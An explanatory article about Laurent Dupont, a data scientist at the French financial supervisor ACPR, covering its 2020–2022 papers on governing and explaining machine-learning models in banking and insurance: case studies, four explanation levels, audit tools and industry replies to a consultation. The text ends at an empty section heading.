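# Laurent Dupont: data scientist at the French financial supervisor ACPR

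## Laurent Dupont's post at the French financial supervisor

Laurent Dupont is a data scientist known for his work at the Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR), which supervises banks and insurers in France. Between June 2020 and January 2022 he signed or co-signed its main texts on how to evaluate artificial intelligence in the firms it supervises. He wrote a discussion paper on the governance of AI in finance with two colleagues. He alone signed the analysis of the industry's replies and, later, the report on a Tech Sprint where teams tried to explain banks' credit-risk models that they could query but not inspect.

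These working texts do not bind banks, but they show that a supervisor's technical staff were working out in some detail, before Europe had a law on AI, what an inspector could reasonably require of a model. The question is still open. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, adding to the existing rules for finance. In *Mettre en œuvre une surveillance efficace de l’IA dans le secteur financier*, Beau (2025), first deputy governor of the Banque de France, the central bank, counted explainability among the new risks that AI brings to the sector, along with fairness and cybersecurity. Explainability means being able to show how a model works and why it gives a particular result.

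### The ACPR and its Fintech-Innovation Hub

France set up the ACPR in 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis. According to ActuIA, an AI trade publication, its purpose is to guarantee financial stability, protect customers and strengthen French influence in European and international bodies. It authorises new firms, checks the models banks and insurers use to calculate their capital, and examines how they treat customers and guard against money laundering. The ACPR operates within the Banque de France, whose governor has also served as its president.

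Dupont's team, the Fintech-Innovation Hub, dates from June 2016, according to the introduction to *La data représente un « potentiel de changement majeur »* (Toucinho, 2017), an interview with Nathalie Beaudemoulin, the Hub's coordinator at the time. The ACPR says it created the Hub because applications involving innovative projects had become noticeably more frequent, and the applicants needed help understanding the regulation and which legal status would fit their plans. Some also needed several authorities at once. For example, a start-up that wants to offer both payments and investment services has to deal with the Banque de France for payments and the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), the markets regulator, for investment services. The Hub, which reports to the ACPR's General Secretary, acts as the go-between.

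Dupont's work belongs to the Hub's research side, which studies technologies that cut across banking and insurance, chiefly AI and blockchain, and publishes discussion papers on them. Since 2019 the ACPR has also run a programme of new tools for its own staff, known as supervisory technology or "suptech". In a November 2020 talk, *Explicabilité de l'IA en finance* (Dupont, 2020), Dupont described the Hub's two aims in AI as promoting its controlled development in finance and preparing supervisors to inspect it. The second aim requires more than general principles, because someone has to know what an inspector would actually do when faced with a model.

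### Machine learning, black boxes and post-hoc explanation

Most of the AI in these texts is machine learning. In *Intelligence artificielle*, the ACPR's earlier report on AI, Fliche and Yang (2018) defined machine learning as the set of algorithms that learn by identifying relations between data and so produce predictive models on their own. They deliberately limited "AI" to programs of this kind, which excluded most office automation.

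Lending is the easiest illustration. A bank could write a rule by hand: refuse the loan if repayments would exceed a third of the applicant's income. Anyone can read that rule and argue with it. With machine learning the bank instead feeds a program its past loans, together with a record of which borrowers defaulted, and the program fits a formula to them. A simple and long-established formula is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of default *p* as

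p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

where each *x* is a fact about the applicant, such as income or existing debt, and each *b* is a weight that the program has found in the data. The result is still readable. If the weight on income is negative, more income lowers the predicted risk, for every applicant, provided that the other facts stay the same. A random forest offers no such convenience. It combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of them a chain of yes-or-no questions, and income may raise the risk along one branch and lower it along another. No single number in the model states what income does.

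People often call such a model a black box, a term Dupont defined in two ways in his Tech Sprint report. Strictly, a black box is a model whose inner workings are hidden, so an observer sees only its inputs and outputs. By extension, the term also covers models that are open to inspection but too complex to understand as a whole. His example is a deep neural network, as opposed to a linear regression. The distinction matters to a supervisor because a bank can reveal a hidden model by handing over its code, but if the model is too complex, an inspector with all the code may still be unable to tell a refused customer what counted against her.

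One response is to train the model to predict and explain at the same time. The other is post-hoc explanation ("post-modélisation" in the ACPR's French texts), which applies a separate method to a model that is already trained. In its crudest form, the analyst takes one refused applicant, raises the income figure step by step, keeps everything else fixed and watches how the predicted risk changes. This works on any model the analyst can query, which is why post-hoc methods suit an outsider. But it describes the model's behaviour around one case without showing how the model works. It can also test unrealistic cases, since an applicant with four times the income and the same job, rent and savings may resemble nobody in the bank's data.

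### Why a supervisor needs data scientists

Banks use credit scores to assess loan applicants and to sort loans into risk classes. They use these classes to calculate their risk-weighted assets, the total against which they must hold capital. A scoring model that nobody outside the bank can assess is therefore a problem for the supervisor that checks the bank's capital.

In 2018, some firms told the ACPR that they planned to keep a human in charge of the final decision when using algorithms to advise customers and fight money laundering. Fliche and Yang thought the precaution understandable but gave reasons not to rely on it. An employee takes on more responsibility by contradicting the algorithm than by approving its answer. Employees may catch a glaring error, but they are less well placed to notice a bias that is small in each case and systematic across thousands. An employee who has to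 justify a result may also come up with reasons unrelated to how the algorithm reached it, which misleads the customer and delays the discovery of faults in the model. Fliche and Yang concluded that human review did not reduce the need for work on explainability and testing.

That work takes skills that a financial supervisor doesn't automatically have. The 2018 report recommended that supervisory authorities build up their competence in data analysis and AI, and cited the Monetary Authority of Singapore's recruitment and training programme as an example. In the French text of the discussion paper, *Gouvernance des algorithmes d'intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier*, Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020) observed that a supervisor and a firm's internal auditor could audit AI in the same way, but that the supervisor's task was harder because its remit was much wider. They recommended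 theoretical and practical expertise in data science, along with suitable tools. The Hub already had some of both. During the main workshops behind the paper, data scientists from the ACPR and the firms discussed methods together, and the sessions ended with experiments and an analysis of the firms' code.

An undated ACPR job notice, which survives as a copy on the job board Jobijoba, suggests what the job involves. The data scientist helps build the authority's data skills and define what it expects of financial firms on the governance, auditability and explainability of their algorithms, and also attends or speaks at scientific and industry events. These duties closely match Dupont's published work. The notice requires five years' higher education in a quantitative field, but it advertises a vacancy and isn't about Dupont, so it is no evidence of his own degree.

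### The dated record, 2020 to 2022

Dupont's name first appears on *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020), a discussion paper from June 2020. The title page places all three authors in the Fintech-Innovation Hub and lists them alphabetically, so the order doesn't indicate who did most of the work. The individual chapters are unsigned. The paper establishes that Dupont was a member of the team and shared responsibility for its analysis, but crediting him personally with any one idea in it would be a guess.

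The following month he took part in an online workshop on the paper, in a series that the ACPR hosted for a research programme of the Institut Louis Bachelier. The ACPR's invitation (2020) and the Institut Louis Bachelier's page both list him as "Data Scientist, ACPR", on a panel with a bank's head of research and a mathematician from King's College London. Fliche gave the introduction. The organisers hoped the session would contribute to the public consultation then under way.

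His fullest job title, "Data Scientist senior" in the Hub, comes from ACPR's *« Les lundis de l’IA et de la finance » Conférence sur l’IA explicable* (2020), an account of the conference on explainable AI that the authority organised with the engineering school Télécom Paris on 9 November 2020. The two event notices don't show whether he had been promoted since July or the earlier programme had shortened his title. He was a technical specialist, and Fliche directed the team, according to the November account.

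*Gouvernance des algorithmes d’intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier* (Dupont, 2020), published in December 2020, analyses the replies to the consultation. It has the same main title as the June paper, but Dupont is its only author, so he is responsible for selecting and weighing the replies. Many of the opinions in it belong to the respondents.

Dupont was again the only author of *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence* (Dupont, 2022), published in January 2022, which the ACPR also issued in French as *Tech Sprint sur l’explicabilité des algorithmes d’intelligence artificielle*. The report is the best evidence of how he himself explains the subject, including the two senses of "black box". It is weaker evidence of who devised the event, since he credits the Hub as a whole with creating, organising and running it. Although he is the only named author,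 he writes as an official reporting for his institution, using "we" when he recalls the recommendations of 2020.

No interview with Dupont has been found, nor any published account of his training, his earlier jobs or his post after January 2022. This lack of information is not evidence that he left the ACPR.

### Olivier Fliche and Su Yang

Much more is on record about Olivier Fliche, a co-author of the joint paper, who directed the Hub throughout these years. According to *Olivier Fliche*, an undated biographical note, he began at the French Finance Ministry, went on secondment to the European Commission to help start Solvency II, the EU's capital regime for insurers, and then joined the supervisory authority. Before he turned to technology, he directed the prudential supervision of insurers there and later the supervision of business conduct, meaning how firms treat their customers. He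 also took charge of the ACPR's suptech work. He studied at the École Polytechnique and at the Institut d'études politiques in Paris and is a qualified actuary.

In a 2024 article on AI and the financial system for the Banque de France, Brousse, Fliche and colleagues warned that opaque models are hard to understand and trust, and called for governance adapted to AI. By then, much of the discussion was about generative AI and risks to the whole financial system, such as market concentration. Fliche was still the Hub's director in October 2025, when the programme of a forum listed by the ACPR (2025) named him as moderator of a panel on quantum computing.

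The sources contain little about Su Yang beyond the publications and one conference appearance. An undated ACPR programme lists Yang as a fintech expert and as chair of a panel on AI and supervision.

Fliche and Yang set the direction before Dupont's name appears. They alone signed the December 2018 report, which grew out of a task force of banks, insurers, fintech firms and public authorities. Its members disagreed about what the supervisor should do next. Some wanted a code of conduct, perhaps even of ethics, with practical examples for banking and insurance. Others objected that the industry had too little experience of AI for anyone to write one. Fliche and Yang took the objection seriously, since early rules could block useful applications, but they did not want to wait for the technology to spread before thinking about how firms should govern it. In March 2019 the Hub began exploratory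 work with a few volunteer firms, which led to the June 2020 paper.

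## Case studies in banks and insurers: the 2020 paper on AI governance

In a call for applications for the workshops behind the discussion paper, the ACPR (2019) invited banks, insurers, intermediaries and service providers to submit an algorithm on one of three themes: combating money laundering and terrorist financing, internal models for calculating capital requirements, and customer protection. For each theme, it planned to study one firm in depth for up to three months and two or three others mainly through interviews. One or two members of the Hub would work with specialists in the theme and a data scientist from the Banque de France, whom the call doesn't name. The ACPR (2019) reported in its May review that the first workshop had begun in April 2019 and included Tracfin, the finance ministry's anti-money-laundering unit.

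The ACPR promised the firms that nothing it learned would lead to supervisory action. Its staff were bound by professional secrecy, and it would publish only anonymised lessons. In return, the firms could not claim that the ACPR had approved their algorithms. The main participants opened their source code to their own supervisor's data scientists, which these terms probably made easier.

The firms volunteered and picked the algorithm, and the ACPR wanted systems already in operation or well advanced, so a bank whose project had failed had little reason to apply. Outsiders can't check the figures against a named firm. The cases are good evidence of the problems that arise when a firm puts machine learning into a working process, and of the solutions some firms chose, but they don't establish how common those solutions were or what gain a typical bank should expect. Dupont and his colleagues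 state that their descriptions are not an evaluation of the algorithms.

### Sanctions alerts and suspicious transactions

The main money-laundering workshop dealt with sanctions. Banks must freeze the assets of people and organisations on official lists, and most use software that compares payment messages with those lists and raises an alert for each possible match. At the bank studied, a first-line team checked each alert against a set of decision rules. It passed unresolved alerts to a second-line compliance team, which could release the payment, reject it, or report to the authorities that the customer merely shared a name with someone on a list.

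The bank trained a neural network, which it named True Positive Acceleration, to pick out the most sensitive alerts and send them straight to the second line. The inputs included characteristics of the message, how alike two names sound, the parts of an address and the meaning of free-text fields. First-line work fell by about 10% (on average, according to the French text), and second-line work rose slightly. The network slightly overfitted its training data, but Dupont and colleagues saw no real danger in that, because any sensitive alert it missed would still go through the ordinary process. In their introduction they call the operational gain from the anti-money-laundering projects "proven", which is a strong word for this one because it was still experimental at the time.

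The bank also kept some first-line analysts labelling transactions in parallel with the algorithm. This took staff time but gave the bank fresh training data and human labels to compare with the network's output. The bank still had to make sure the first line could handle the whole volume again if the system failed.

A second banking group wanted to find transactions odd enough to justify a suspicious activity report to Tracfin. Its existing software scored every transaction by preset rules. Alerts above one threshold went to branch staff, and those above a higher threshold went to the group's Tracfin specialists. The new model ran alongside the rules on all transactions and sent its alerts directly to the specialists. It could also use information that the rules ignored, such as how long the customer had been with the bank and what assets they held. To avoid duplication, it raised an alert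 only if the rules had raised none on the same customer in the previous three months.

About half the training examples were confirmed alerts that staff had raised by hand, and the rest came from the rule software. The rules had given a significant share of the hand-raised alerts a suspicion score of zero. Staff were catching cases that the rules missed, which was a good reason to train a model on their work.

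With the model, the share of alerts that ended in a suspicious activity report doubled. Dupont and colleagues don't give the starting rate or the number of alerts, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. The extra alerts also gave the specialists more work, and the group had started another AI project to send some of the rule software's alerts back to the branches.

### Finding the cases that a model misses

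The doubled rate measures something close to what statisticians call precision:

precision = correct alerts / all alerts

A bank that wants to know what it has missed needs a different ratio, recall:

recall = correct alerts / all cases that deserved an alert

Precision is easy to calculate because staff review every alert. Recall is harder because it depends on false negatives, the cases that should have triggered an alert but didn't, and nobody has reviewed those. The second group's model very likely found suspicious customers whom the rules had missed, but its headline figure doesn't measure how many both systems missed.

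The bank can have first-line analysts label messages in parallel to find sensitive ones that the network left in the ordinary queue. It can add these misses to the training data and see whether they become more frequent as payment patterns change. This check cannot catch a sanctioned person whom the older screening tool fails to flag, because the network processes only alerts that the tool has already raised.

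The second group did no such labelling. Its AI team argued that any sample with enough false negatives to be useful would be too large to review. This is plausible, since if one unflagged transaction in 100,000 were suspicious, analysts would have to read a million to find ten. The group could have lowered the alert threshold or sent a fixed number of the most suspicious remaining cases for review, but its team expected either method to overload the staff. It therefore had no regular measure of the suspicious transactions it missed. It did monitor the model's inputs and the distribution of its scores, which can show that something has changed but not that the model has missed a particular launderer.

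Dupont and his colleagues thought each choice probably suited its context. Their French text also supports a legal reason that they don't give. It separates a duty of means in anti-money-laundering work from a duty of result for asset freezes and embargoes. A bank that lets a sanctioned payment through has failed in its duty however careful it was, so it has more reason to run a continuous check. The English version combines the two duties under the heading of money laundering.

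The problem of missed cases has, if anything, become more pressing. According to slides that the ACPR (2025) prepared for an October 2025 forum, AI in this field is still most often used to rank alerts so that those unlikely to need closer examination can be eliminated. In the 2019 sanctions project, a person still saw the alerts that the network misjudged, but a person may not see those that a bank wrongly eliminates. By June 2026, official guidance had also caught up with practice. The ACPR (2026) cited joint guidelines with Tracfin that list several uses of AI, including customer profiling.

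### Credit and home insurance

For the theme of internal models, the applicants instead proposed credit models, which are closely related. One banking group showed three scoring models. Dupont and colleagues describe one in detail, a model for household equipment loans, where the bank wanted to answer customers within five minutes. It used gradient tree boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Fixed rules on matters such as age and excessive debt carried more weight than the score, and an employee could overrule the outcome in either direction.

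The group measured the improvement with the Gini score, which equals 2 × AUC − 1. AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. A model that guesses at random has a Gini score of 0, and a perfect model has a score of 1. For household equipment, the gain over the traditional model was only a few percentage points, though even a small gain generally meant a significant fall in expected losses. The largest gain was 23 points, on a model that had been poor. None of the new models had yet replaced the old ones.

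A consulting firm presented a more cautious way to estimate the probability of default. It built a logistic regression, then trained several hundred more complex models and kept the best as a challenger. In the case studied, 20% of the borrowers accounted for 80% of the regression's errors. The software identified the groups that the regression misjudged, and a risk expert wrote a limited number of simple rules to correct it for them. The bank scored customers with only the regression and the rules, and used the complex model only to find the regression's mistakes. For this product, which the firm was selling, the reported Gini gain was around 5%, with about 50% higher returns for the same appetite for risk.

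The customer-protection workshop looked at an insurer that pre-filled home insurance quotes for people who already held another policy, such as car insurance. Its models used neighbourhood statistics, building data and the customer's postal and email addresses to predict details such as whether the home was a house or a flat, whether the customer owned it and how many rooms it had. They were right about these three details 90% of the time, allowing an error of one room. The insurer at first ticked the option to cover valuables on every quote, but 60% of customers unticked it, so the insurer began ticking it only when the model predicted that the customer would want the cover. A wrong prediction can hurt a customer who doesn't notice it, because it becomes a false declaration to the insurer, so a pop-up window told customers to check the details.

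### Four criteria that compete

From this work the authors drew four criteria for judging an algorithm:

- **Data management** covers the quality and documentation of the data, the legal limits on its use, and the search for discriminatory bias.
- **Performance** means accuracy, or success by a business measure that is compatible with the firm's legal duties.
- **Stability** means that the model keeps behaving as expected over time and on new data.
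- **Explainability** is the criterion they considered most distinctive of AI.

They held that a firm usually can't maximise all four at once, and the cases show why. The consulting firm gave up the complex model and kept one that people could read. An insurer has to leave out variables that the law forbids in pricing, even if they would improve its predictions, and make sure the model can't infer them from others. There can also be a conflict within stability, because retraining a model on recent data keeps it up to date but may change the answer it gives the same applicant. The bank may later have to reproduce and explain the old decision, so the authors proposed archiving every version used in production.

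The trade-off between accuracy and explainability is loose. Dupont and colleagues concede in an appendix that any ranking of algorithms by simplicity is highly subjective, since a random forest with thousands of trees is typically much harder to understand than a neural network with a dozen neurons. They also found that firms were neglecting fairness more than trading it off against other criteria. Few had analysed it further than they had with older methods, and firms tended to overlook the risk that a model would reinforce biases already in the data.

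### The four explanation levels

"Explainable" is too vague a requirement for an inspector to apply. The paper's best-known proposal divides it into four levels of increasing depth:

1. **Observation:** What does the algorithm do, and what is it for? An information sheet or a study of its outputs is enough.
2. **Justification:** Why does it give this result? The answer may be a simplified list of reasons, perhaps with a counterfactual, such as the income at which the bank would have granted the loan.
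3. **Approximation:** How does it work? Analysts apply explanatory methods to the model and study its structure.
4. **Replication:** How can one prove that it works correctly? This takes a line-by-line review of the code, a full analysis of the data and an examination of the model's parameters.

Each level describes an explanation, not a model. A firm can explain the same decision tree at level 4 by setting out every branch, or at level 1 by saying that it is a decision tree that uses certain variables. Level 4 aims to reproduce the model's behaviour exactly, which doesn't require understanding every inner detail. That understanding may be impossible for a deep neural network. Some firms had already tried replication by writing the same algorithm in several programming languages, in some cases three. Outside software makes the two highest levels difficult, because even a simple regression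 relies on several external libraries, and an auditor can't review the closed-source ones.

The wording of level 1 above follows the French text. The English text gives level 1 the technical question "How does the algorithm work?", which is also the question for level 3, so the two levels are hard to tell apart. In a nearby passage of the French, Dupont and his co-authors connect auditing with *how* an algorithm works, and the needs of customers and staff with *why* it reaches a decision. The English swaps the two. The French must be the intended version because it fits the rest of the scheme, in which an insurance customer asking for a quote gets reasons at level 2 and an auditor gets an account of the workings at level 3. There is a smaller slip in the second money-laundering case, where the French attributes some false *negatives* to factors that the bank cannot observe and the English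 has false positives.

The level of explanation depends on who receives it and on what could go wrong if AI takes over part of the process. Dupont and colleagues applied these two criteria to four uses of AI.

| Use of AI | Who receives the explanation | Main risks | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing compensation for a claim | Customer | Dissatisfaction | 1 |
| | Internal control | Operational, compliance, financial | 2 |
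| | Auditor | Operational, compliance, financial | 3 |
| Pre-filling an insurance quote | Customer | Misleading information, bias | 2 |
| | Internal control or internal auditor | Misleading information, bias | 3 |
| Calculating solvency margins | Validation team | Wrong solvency figure, compliance | 4 |
| | Governing bodies | Wrong solvency figure, compliance | 2 |
| Raising alerts for asset freezes | Second-line analyst | None, if working methods stay the same | 1 |
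| | Internal control | Missed cases, false alarms, compliance | 2 |
| | Auditor | Missed cases, false alarms, compliance | 3 |

The asset-freeze rows match the sanctions project. The analyst compares the payment message with the list entry to decide whether both refer to the same person. She doesn't need to know why the network sent her the alert, so level 1 is enough. That holds only while she keeps making the same checks as before. If she began to trust the network and check less, the risk would no longer be nil. Internal control must notice if the system starts to miss cases or send too many to the second line, so it needs to know why the algorithm produces the results it does. The auditor needs to know how the algorithm works to judge whether it is fit for a task in which the law requires results.

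For customers, the level of explanation varies with risk. An insurance customer should get a level 1 explanation for a compensation offer and level 2 for a quote, where the insurer has a legal duty to give reasons for recommending a product. But the insurer in the workshop did not consider it very important to explain individual predictions to customers, and preferred to ask them to confirm the details. The workshop also did not explore explanations for internal control or auditors in this case, although the table sets level 3 for them. The levels are therefore the authors' proposals rather than a record of what firms were doing. They are headed "required" in French and "appropriate" in English, and the English word better suits a consultation paper.

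### What staff should and should not do

The authors wanted employees who work with an algorithm to stay independent of it, and repeated the 2018 report's warning about deferring to the machine. The French text says more bluntly that an employee may prefer to follow the algorithm's mistakes because nobody can blame her for them. In their view, a firm should therefore decide in advance when staff must review a result and write the rules into its internal control procedures.

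The 2018 report had also warned of employees giving reasons unrelated to the algorithm's own. The authors' firmest advice, which addresses this danger, is that staff should have no part in determining or wording the algorithm's explanations.

An explanation taken directly from the software may be useless to the person who needs it. The second banking group in the money-laundering workshops had this problem with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input variables. The group's data scientists could work with the SHAP values, but tables of them proved unsuitable for compliance staff. The group held sessions with those staff to learn what they needed, then built a graphical display based on the same values.

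Dupont and colleagues also thought that the people who use an algorithm's results should not monitor it. The sanctions project did not quite meet that standard, because the second-line analysts who approved or rejected the payments were also responsible for making sure the algorithm worked properly.

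## The November 2020 lecture and the replies from industry

Dupont and colleagues asked for replies to their discussion paper by 4 September 2020. In November, a month before publishing his analysis of the replies, Dupont lectured on explainability at the online conference with Télécom Paris. The lecture is the clearest statement under his name alone of how a financial firm should choose a model, although its subtitle, "the supervisor's point of view", indicates that he was also speaking for the ACPR.

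### An order of preference for models

The four explanation levels apply to a model that a firm has already chosen. In the lecture, Dupont started earlier and recommended an order in which to look for one:

1. Build a high-performing model.
2. Look for an interpretable model that performs about as well.
3. Failing that, optimise with a challenger model.
4. Failing that, use a hybrid model.
5. Failing that, produce post-hoc explanations.

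In every case, the firm should publish the performance of the best interpretable model.

An interpretable model is one that people can read directly, such as a small logistic regression. The bank starts with a high-performing model, which it might then discard, because otherwise nobody would know how much performance is lost by using the interpretable one. Suppose that a bank's most accurate credit model has a Gini score of 0.62 and its best regression reaches 0.60. The bank can then decide whether a gain of 0.02 justifies using a model that nobody can read. The slide has no threshold for "about as well", which matters in lending because even small gains count.

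The slide covers the third and fourth steps very briefly, but the consulting firm's credit model from the workshops fits both because it used a complex challenger model to correct a readable regression. Dupont called the result a hybrid in his December analysis.

The instruction to publish applies even to a bank that ends up using a black box. If the bank has to disclose that a readable model came within two points of the black box, an inspector can ask why it didn't use the readable model. The slide doesn't specify whether the figure should go to the public or only to the supervisor. Banks would probably find it much easier to accept disclosing it only to the supervisor.

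### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Shortly before presenting this order, Dupont cited a 2018 paper in which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes when the stakes are high and use interpretable models instead. Dupont contrasted a "normative" approach, which trains an interpretable model, with a "descriptive" one, which produces post-hoc explanations. His order puts the normative approach first, so he mostly agreed with Rudin, but disagreed at the fifth step, where he let a firm keep its black box and explain it afterwards, without making an exception for high-stakes decisions.

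A good argument supports the stricter view. A post-hoc explanation simplifies the model, so in some cases it will be wrong about what the model did. If it were never wrong, the bank could use it in place of the model. A customer refused a loan can't tell whether the explanation is wrong in her case.

Dupont returned to Rudin in a footnote to his 2022 report. In the French version, he wrote that her idea is often an ideal to aim for rather than a realistic goal. In the blunter English version, he called it "often an ideal situation but unreachable in practice". He gave no reasons in either version. He also wrote in the French version that Rudin wants to ban black boxes, but in the English version that she wants to avoid them.

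The nearest thing to an argument is a slide from the 2020 lecture on the limits of explainability, with the English subtitle "the return of the blackbox". It names three difficult areas:

- **Unsupervised learning** looks for groups or anomalies without examples of the right answer. It is therefore hard to establish that an interpretable model does the job about as well.
- **Language processing** works on text, where there is no short list of named facts, such as income and debt, to which an explanation could refer.
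- **Vendors' models** may come without their code or training data.

The slide also cites a paper on model inversion attacks, which try to recover information about the training data from a model. It also cites an American study in which face recognition experts performed better with AI as a partner, which suggests that people can benefit from a system without seeing inside it. An unsigned slide in ACPR's *Bienvenue à l’atelier Intelligence Artificielle !* (2021) reuses this material under the question of whether the black box is sometimes a necessary evil.

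These obstacles are real, but none applies to an ordinary credit score that a bank builds itself from tables of past loans. For such a score, the disagreement with Rudin is only about how much accuracy the best interpretable model loses, a figure Dupont wanted firms to publish.

### A toolkit for inspectors

In the June paper, Dupont and colleagues had already proposed a two-part method for auditing an AI system. In the analytical part, the auditor examines the source code, the data and the documentation, which should follow a standard where one exists. The empirical part uses explanatory methods and two tests that work even on a black box. For these tests, the auditor prepares a benchmark dataset to run through the system and a challenger model to compare with it.

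In the lecture, Dupont turned this into a proposed "toolkit" showing which tools suit the data, the algorithm and the model. The algorithm is the learning procedure, and the model is what it produces from a particular dataset, so two banks using the same algorithm can get different models.

| Audit tool | Data | Algorithm or AI service | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive standards | Datasheets, data statements | Factsheets | Model cards |
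| Static analysis | Exploratory analysis | Source code | A few standards, for deep learning only |
| Explanatory methods | Methods applied before modelling | Methods that learn to explain while learning to predict | Post-hoc methods |
| Empirical tests | Benchmark datasets | Challenger algorithms | Challenger models |

An inspector examining a credit-scoring model might start with the datasheet, which describes where the past loans came from, and the model card, which gives the model's purpose and performance. She could then read the code and apply a post-hoc explanation method to some refused applications. Finally, she could run loans with known outcomes through the model and count its mistakes, or train her own model and study the borrowers on whom the two disagree. These last two tests matter most when a vendor won't reveal how its product works, and industry objected to them more than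 to any other part of the toolkit.

### Who replied to the consultation

The ACPR received 26 written replies from banks, technology providers, consulting firms, professional associations and research institutes. Almost all of them covered all 23 questions, and their average length was 18 pages. The ACPR also held about ten telephone interviews. The previous consultation, on Fliche and Yang's 2018 report, had drawn 36 written replies.

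Dupont blamed the relatively low number of replies on the breadth of the questionnaire and admitted that the ACPR should have made it clearer that partial replies were useful. Some organisations had not replied because they had no objection to the principles, and some associations couldn't combine their members' views into a single reply. He also conceded that the paper had left out the many uses of language processing that respondents reported, such as chatbots and the analysis of customers' emails, to concentrate on critical business processes. He promised that future studies would include them.

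Replies from a self-selected group like this can reveal objections that the authors had missed, and the reasons for them, but not how common those objections are among French banks and insurers, particularly as Dupont mostly writes "some", "several" or "many" without giving numbers. Contented firms may be underrepresented because they had little reason to write, and firms without specialists because they would have struggled to fill 18 pages. In his shorter summary, Dupont wrote that the replies supported the paper's principles, and in 2022 he went further and said that the consultation had confirmed their relevance. The first claim fairly describes the replies, but replies from 26 volunteers are rather weak evidence for the second.

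### Objections to the four levels

Respondents generally accepted the definitions and the two criteria for choosing a level (the recipient and the risk). Their main difficulty was distinguishing level 2 from level 3, the levels they considered most important, because a level 2 justification may be a simplified level 3 result. Some suggested three levels instead of four. Nearly all wanted worked examples, such as a refused loan explained at each level.

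They found the two ends of the scale less useful. They thought level 1 mainly served people who were curious about a model but did not need to understand it. Level 4 was hard to reach in practice and seemed more like a check that the software was correctly built than an explanation. Some feared that it would lead to excessive demands, such as access to a supplier's code, without helping the people affected.

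Several respondents raised a more basic problem, which is that some explanatory methods rely on highly improbable data points or give radically different explanations for two nearly identical cases. Dupont wrote that they were right. If two applicants differ by ten euros of income and the method attributes one refusal to debt and the other to age, at least one of the explanations is suspect. These respondents wanted the choice of level to take the explanation's stability into account. The four levels rank explanations by depth, so a deep explanation can still be unreliable.

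Few respondents wanted to change the levels the paper had proposed for particular uses, and those who did mostly wanted deeper explanations. For the asset-freeze alerts, some wanted the compliance analyst to get level 3 instead of level 1, so that she could learn to trust the model and concentrate on the variables it had highlighted. One recommended level 4. A deeper explanation might help her work faster, but the paper had chosen level 1 on the assumption that her checks would not change. Another respondent warned that people are too easily seduced by explanations, and that the most convincing ones tell a story by sacrificing completeness or accuracy.

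Counterfactual explanations also met resistance. Many respondents barely knew them. Some lenders keep the details of their scoring secret so that applicants can't falsify their declarations. A counterfactual undermines this secrecy by telling a refused applicant what income would have been enough. One respondent described a credit model in which the most important variable had become the number of recent small cash withdrawals. The local regulator insisted on secrecy, because anyone who knew the thresholds could have changed their withdrawals to get a loan. One respondent, however, saw counterfactuals as a way to protect trade secrets, since they reveal only part of the model.

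Respondents used all the methods the paper listed for explaining data before modelling and several of its post-hoc methods, but no respondent used one that trains a model to predict and explain at the same time. One professional association reported that relatively few explanatory methods were in production.

### Governance and outsourcing

Respondents disagreed about how far employees should be free to overrule a model. Some wanted firms to encourage staff to question the model's results. One said that advisers who deal with customers remotely are no better than the AI at judging risk, and that their overrides had reportedly led the firm to take greater risks. This seriously challenges the paper's emphasis on independent staff, but one firm's experience, reported without figures, can't settle the question.

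Respondents were similarly split over having people do the same work in parallel with an algorithm, as the bank in the sanctions project did. Several liked this because it maintains human skills and continuously tests the algorithm. One objected to the cost and pointed out that the old tool may no longer exist, which would leave staff nothing to work with. That respondent thought parallel work belonged in the construction phase.

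Some respondents would let machine learning make the predictions in the models that banks and insurers use to calculate capital, provided that the firm defined its scope and could show a real improvement. Others would use it only to discover new variables or rules for a conventional model. One respondent thought it unrealistic to lighten the initial validation of machine learning models, because banks' risk departments require independent reviews that don't fit a short cycle. Another saw tension between data protection rules, which limit how long a firm may keep personal data, and the need to keep records of individual decisions to explain them later.

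Outsourcing makes explanation even harder. A cloud provider may change a model or its software without warning, so the bank can no longer reproduce an old decision. Even a bank that recovers the code and data may lack the knowledge to rebuild the model. Respondents also feared that a supplier would train its product on one bank's data and sell it to competitors. One respondent argued instead that specialist suppliers invest more in research and attract better scientists, so they may offer better security and newer methods. Both views can be true, and a bank might reasonably buy a better model that it is less able to explain.

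Many respondents commented on regulation, although the questionnaire contained no question about it. Several argued that the explainability requirement should depend on the risk and the use, and that using AI should not by itself raise it. Insurers thought their sector's existing rules could cover AI. Dupont said that the suggestions he listed for supervisors came from the market and were not ACPR positions.

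### The dispute over audit tests

Several respondents accepted benchmark datasets for a firm's internal audit but objected to a supervisor using them. They said that synthetic data might not be a relevant test, and that real data from the supervisor might be larger and go back further than the bank's own, which would make the comparison unfair. A common dataset is also hard to build because fields can differ in structure and meaning from bank to bank. In the respondents' view, the auditor should ask whether the bank built the best model it could from its data. That is a fair test of the modellers, but a supervisor also has to know whether the model estimates risk correctly, because a bank with poor data can build the best model it can and still hold too little capital.

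Respondents were also sceptical of challenger models. One thought that an auditor, working quickly and perhaps without the bank's data, was unlikely to beat a model that a team had spent months developing. If the challenger did worse, the auditor could conclude nothing. There was also no standard way to run a model outside the environment where the bank had built it. Respondents suggested a consistency analysis as an easier alternative. It checks whether the model's results match, within an agreed margin, those expected from regulation and other requirements.

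The practical objections are convincing. The claim that nothing can be learned from a weaker challenger model is less convincing, because it assumes that only overall accuracy matters. A model that is worse on average may still reveal a group of borrowers whom the bank's model misjudges. Banks and their suppliers also have an interest in a lighter audit. Dupont kept both tests in his November toolkit, two months after the deadline for replies, and reported the objections at length in December.

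One respondent asked whether the supervisor has to explain its models too. If an inspector's challenger model finds suspicious transactions that the bank has missed, does the supervisor have to explain that model to prove that the findings are valid? Dupont called the question noteworthy but did not answer it.

### Télécom Paris and the needs of supervisors

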